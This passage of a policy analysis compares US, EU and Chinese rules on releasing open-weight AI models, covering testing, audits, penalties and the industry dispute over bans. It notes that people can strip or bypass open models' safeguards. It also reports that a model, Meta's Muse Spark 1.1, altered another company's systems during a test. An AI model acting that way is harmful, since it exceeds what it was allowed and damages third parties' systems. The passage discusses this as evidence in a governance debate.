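SB 53 has its own version of marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open model, to show that information was already available. This baseline avoids the problem of many small increases in risk adding up.

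As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It also applies to large developers of frontier models, whether or not they publish the weights, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a developer to show that an altered copy of its model is safe before publishing the weights.

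Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit duty. A developer of open models should check how the bill defines a covered company and model before assuming that its analysis for California also applies in Illinois. It should also check what the auditor must examine. An audit of whether a company followed its own framework would not show what M can do after retraining, unless the company had committed in the framework to testing that.

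As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Certification would be voluntary, so the bill would affect only those open-weight developers that wanted the protection. A certificate for an open model should cover the altered versions that people are likely to make. Otherwise a developer could gain protection by testing a version that attackers will not use.

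### What China's framework asks

China's binding AI rules mostly govern services. Measures from 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. A company that only posts weights on a foreign website is not clearly offering such a service.

The newest guidance, version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework, covers more. The national standards committee TC260 published it on 14 September 2026 under the direction of the country's internet regulator, according to the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Open models were already a concern in version 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as partly a response to their worldwide spread.

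TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because a single company designs each model's safeguards under rules that outsiders cannot easily audit. The framework therefore treats neither kind of release as safe in itself.

Companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, China's national radio, 2026). In the article, an official at a research institute that helped write the framework describes three layers of checking, in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators review some cases. Developers of open models outside China rarely face all three.

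The framework also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models, according to the interviewer in a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The guest, law scholar Wen Yuheng, explains that the framework is guidance and not binding law, but that regulators can use it to assess the companies they supervise. Chinese developers therefore have good reason to follow it, although it contains no penalties of its own.

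China may set firmer limits on releasing open models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also warned about the pace of AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that China is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. An article from a state broadcaster's media account, which appears in HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, similarly calls for tests of dangerous abilities before release, and for incident reports and rules for derivatives afterwards.

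Chinese companies may not wait for such rules. In December DeepSeek published a framework that sets conditions for future releases and restricts when the company will open the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek had previously published little of this kind.

### The dispute over what the rules should be

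The industry letter of 24 July 2026 opposed a ban. CBS News reports that its signatories accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that openness makes advanced AI more accessible, lets people find and fix weaknesses, and gives defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools. They also warned that early restrictions could stifle competition or push innovation abroad. In a separate letter, nearly 200 founders of American start-ups told the government that banning Chinese open models would badly hurt new companies.

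These are good reasons not to ban open-weight models as a class, but much weaker reasons not to test them, because a model that passes would still be available to everyone. Not all the signatories depend on open models for their income, since Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed ones.

Anthropic set out its own position days later, according to *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. He argues that nobody can recall published weights, which strictly supports requiring more evidence for open models than for closed ones. Equal testing would at least end the incentive to publish weights to avoid a review.

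Guillaume Princen, who heads Anthropic's international business, said in October that open models carry more risk "by definition", as Bergen and Mackenzie report in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*. Amodei's stated position is narrower, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*. Princen's claim is too strong, because a small open model that adds nothing to what people can already download may carry far less risk than a powerful hosted one. Anthropic also competes with open models and expects to sell shares to the public. The FTC's chairman has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A test that costs millions of dollars would keep small developers out unless someone else paid for it.

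MacCarthy (2026), who does not sell AI models, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open-weight and closed models should face the same tests. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

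MacCarthy is less convincing on the objection that testing open models is pointless because people will strip out the safeguards. He replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. A better reply is that a worst-case evaluation does not rely on those safeguards. He also wants to ban models that fail, and argues that a ban could reach hosting sites and cloud companies even if it missed private copies. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from casual users, but it would do little against a well-funded group that had already downloaded it, which is why he also wants the United States and China to cooperate.

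Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can work together against security threats and against rivals who train on their models' outputs. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

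The proposal is attractive because it would reward companies for something that currently earns them little. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, similarly wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. But a schedule creates pressure to publish, as Z.AI's two-week timetable for GLM-5.3 did. If a company could lose its antitrust protection by missing a deadline, both the company and its evaluator would have a reason to approve a model of doubtful safety. The law would have to extend the deadline whenever a model failed, and the evaluator would have to test altered copies. The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe to publish.

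### The rules side by side

Özcan and colleagues found no common standard across countries for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. A developer whose model is available worldwide may have to satisfy several of these rules at once:

| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | Evidence required | Who checks | Penalty | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | General-purpose model on the EU market | Copyright policy and training summary; technical and test records unless exempt | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Open-source models escape the documentation duties |
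| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evaluations, attacks on the model, risk assessment, incident reports | AI Office, and outside evaluators under the Code | The same | No exemption |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes damage | Whatever a court orders the manufacturer to disclose | National courts | Compensation | Excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially |
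| US testing framework | A company volunteers an advanced model | Not public by 10 September 2026 | Federal government | None known | Reportedly exempt |
| White House Accord | Signature, so far by six companies | Internal controls and audit reports | External auditor and board committee | None | No separate rule reported |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | Same duties as closed models |
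| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same duties as closed models |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Developing, supplying or using AI; guidance only | Company's self-assessment | Third parties and regulators | None of its own | Warns of removable safeguards; prohibits some conduct by downloaders and users |
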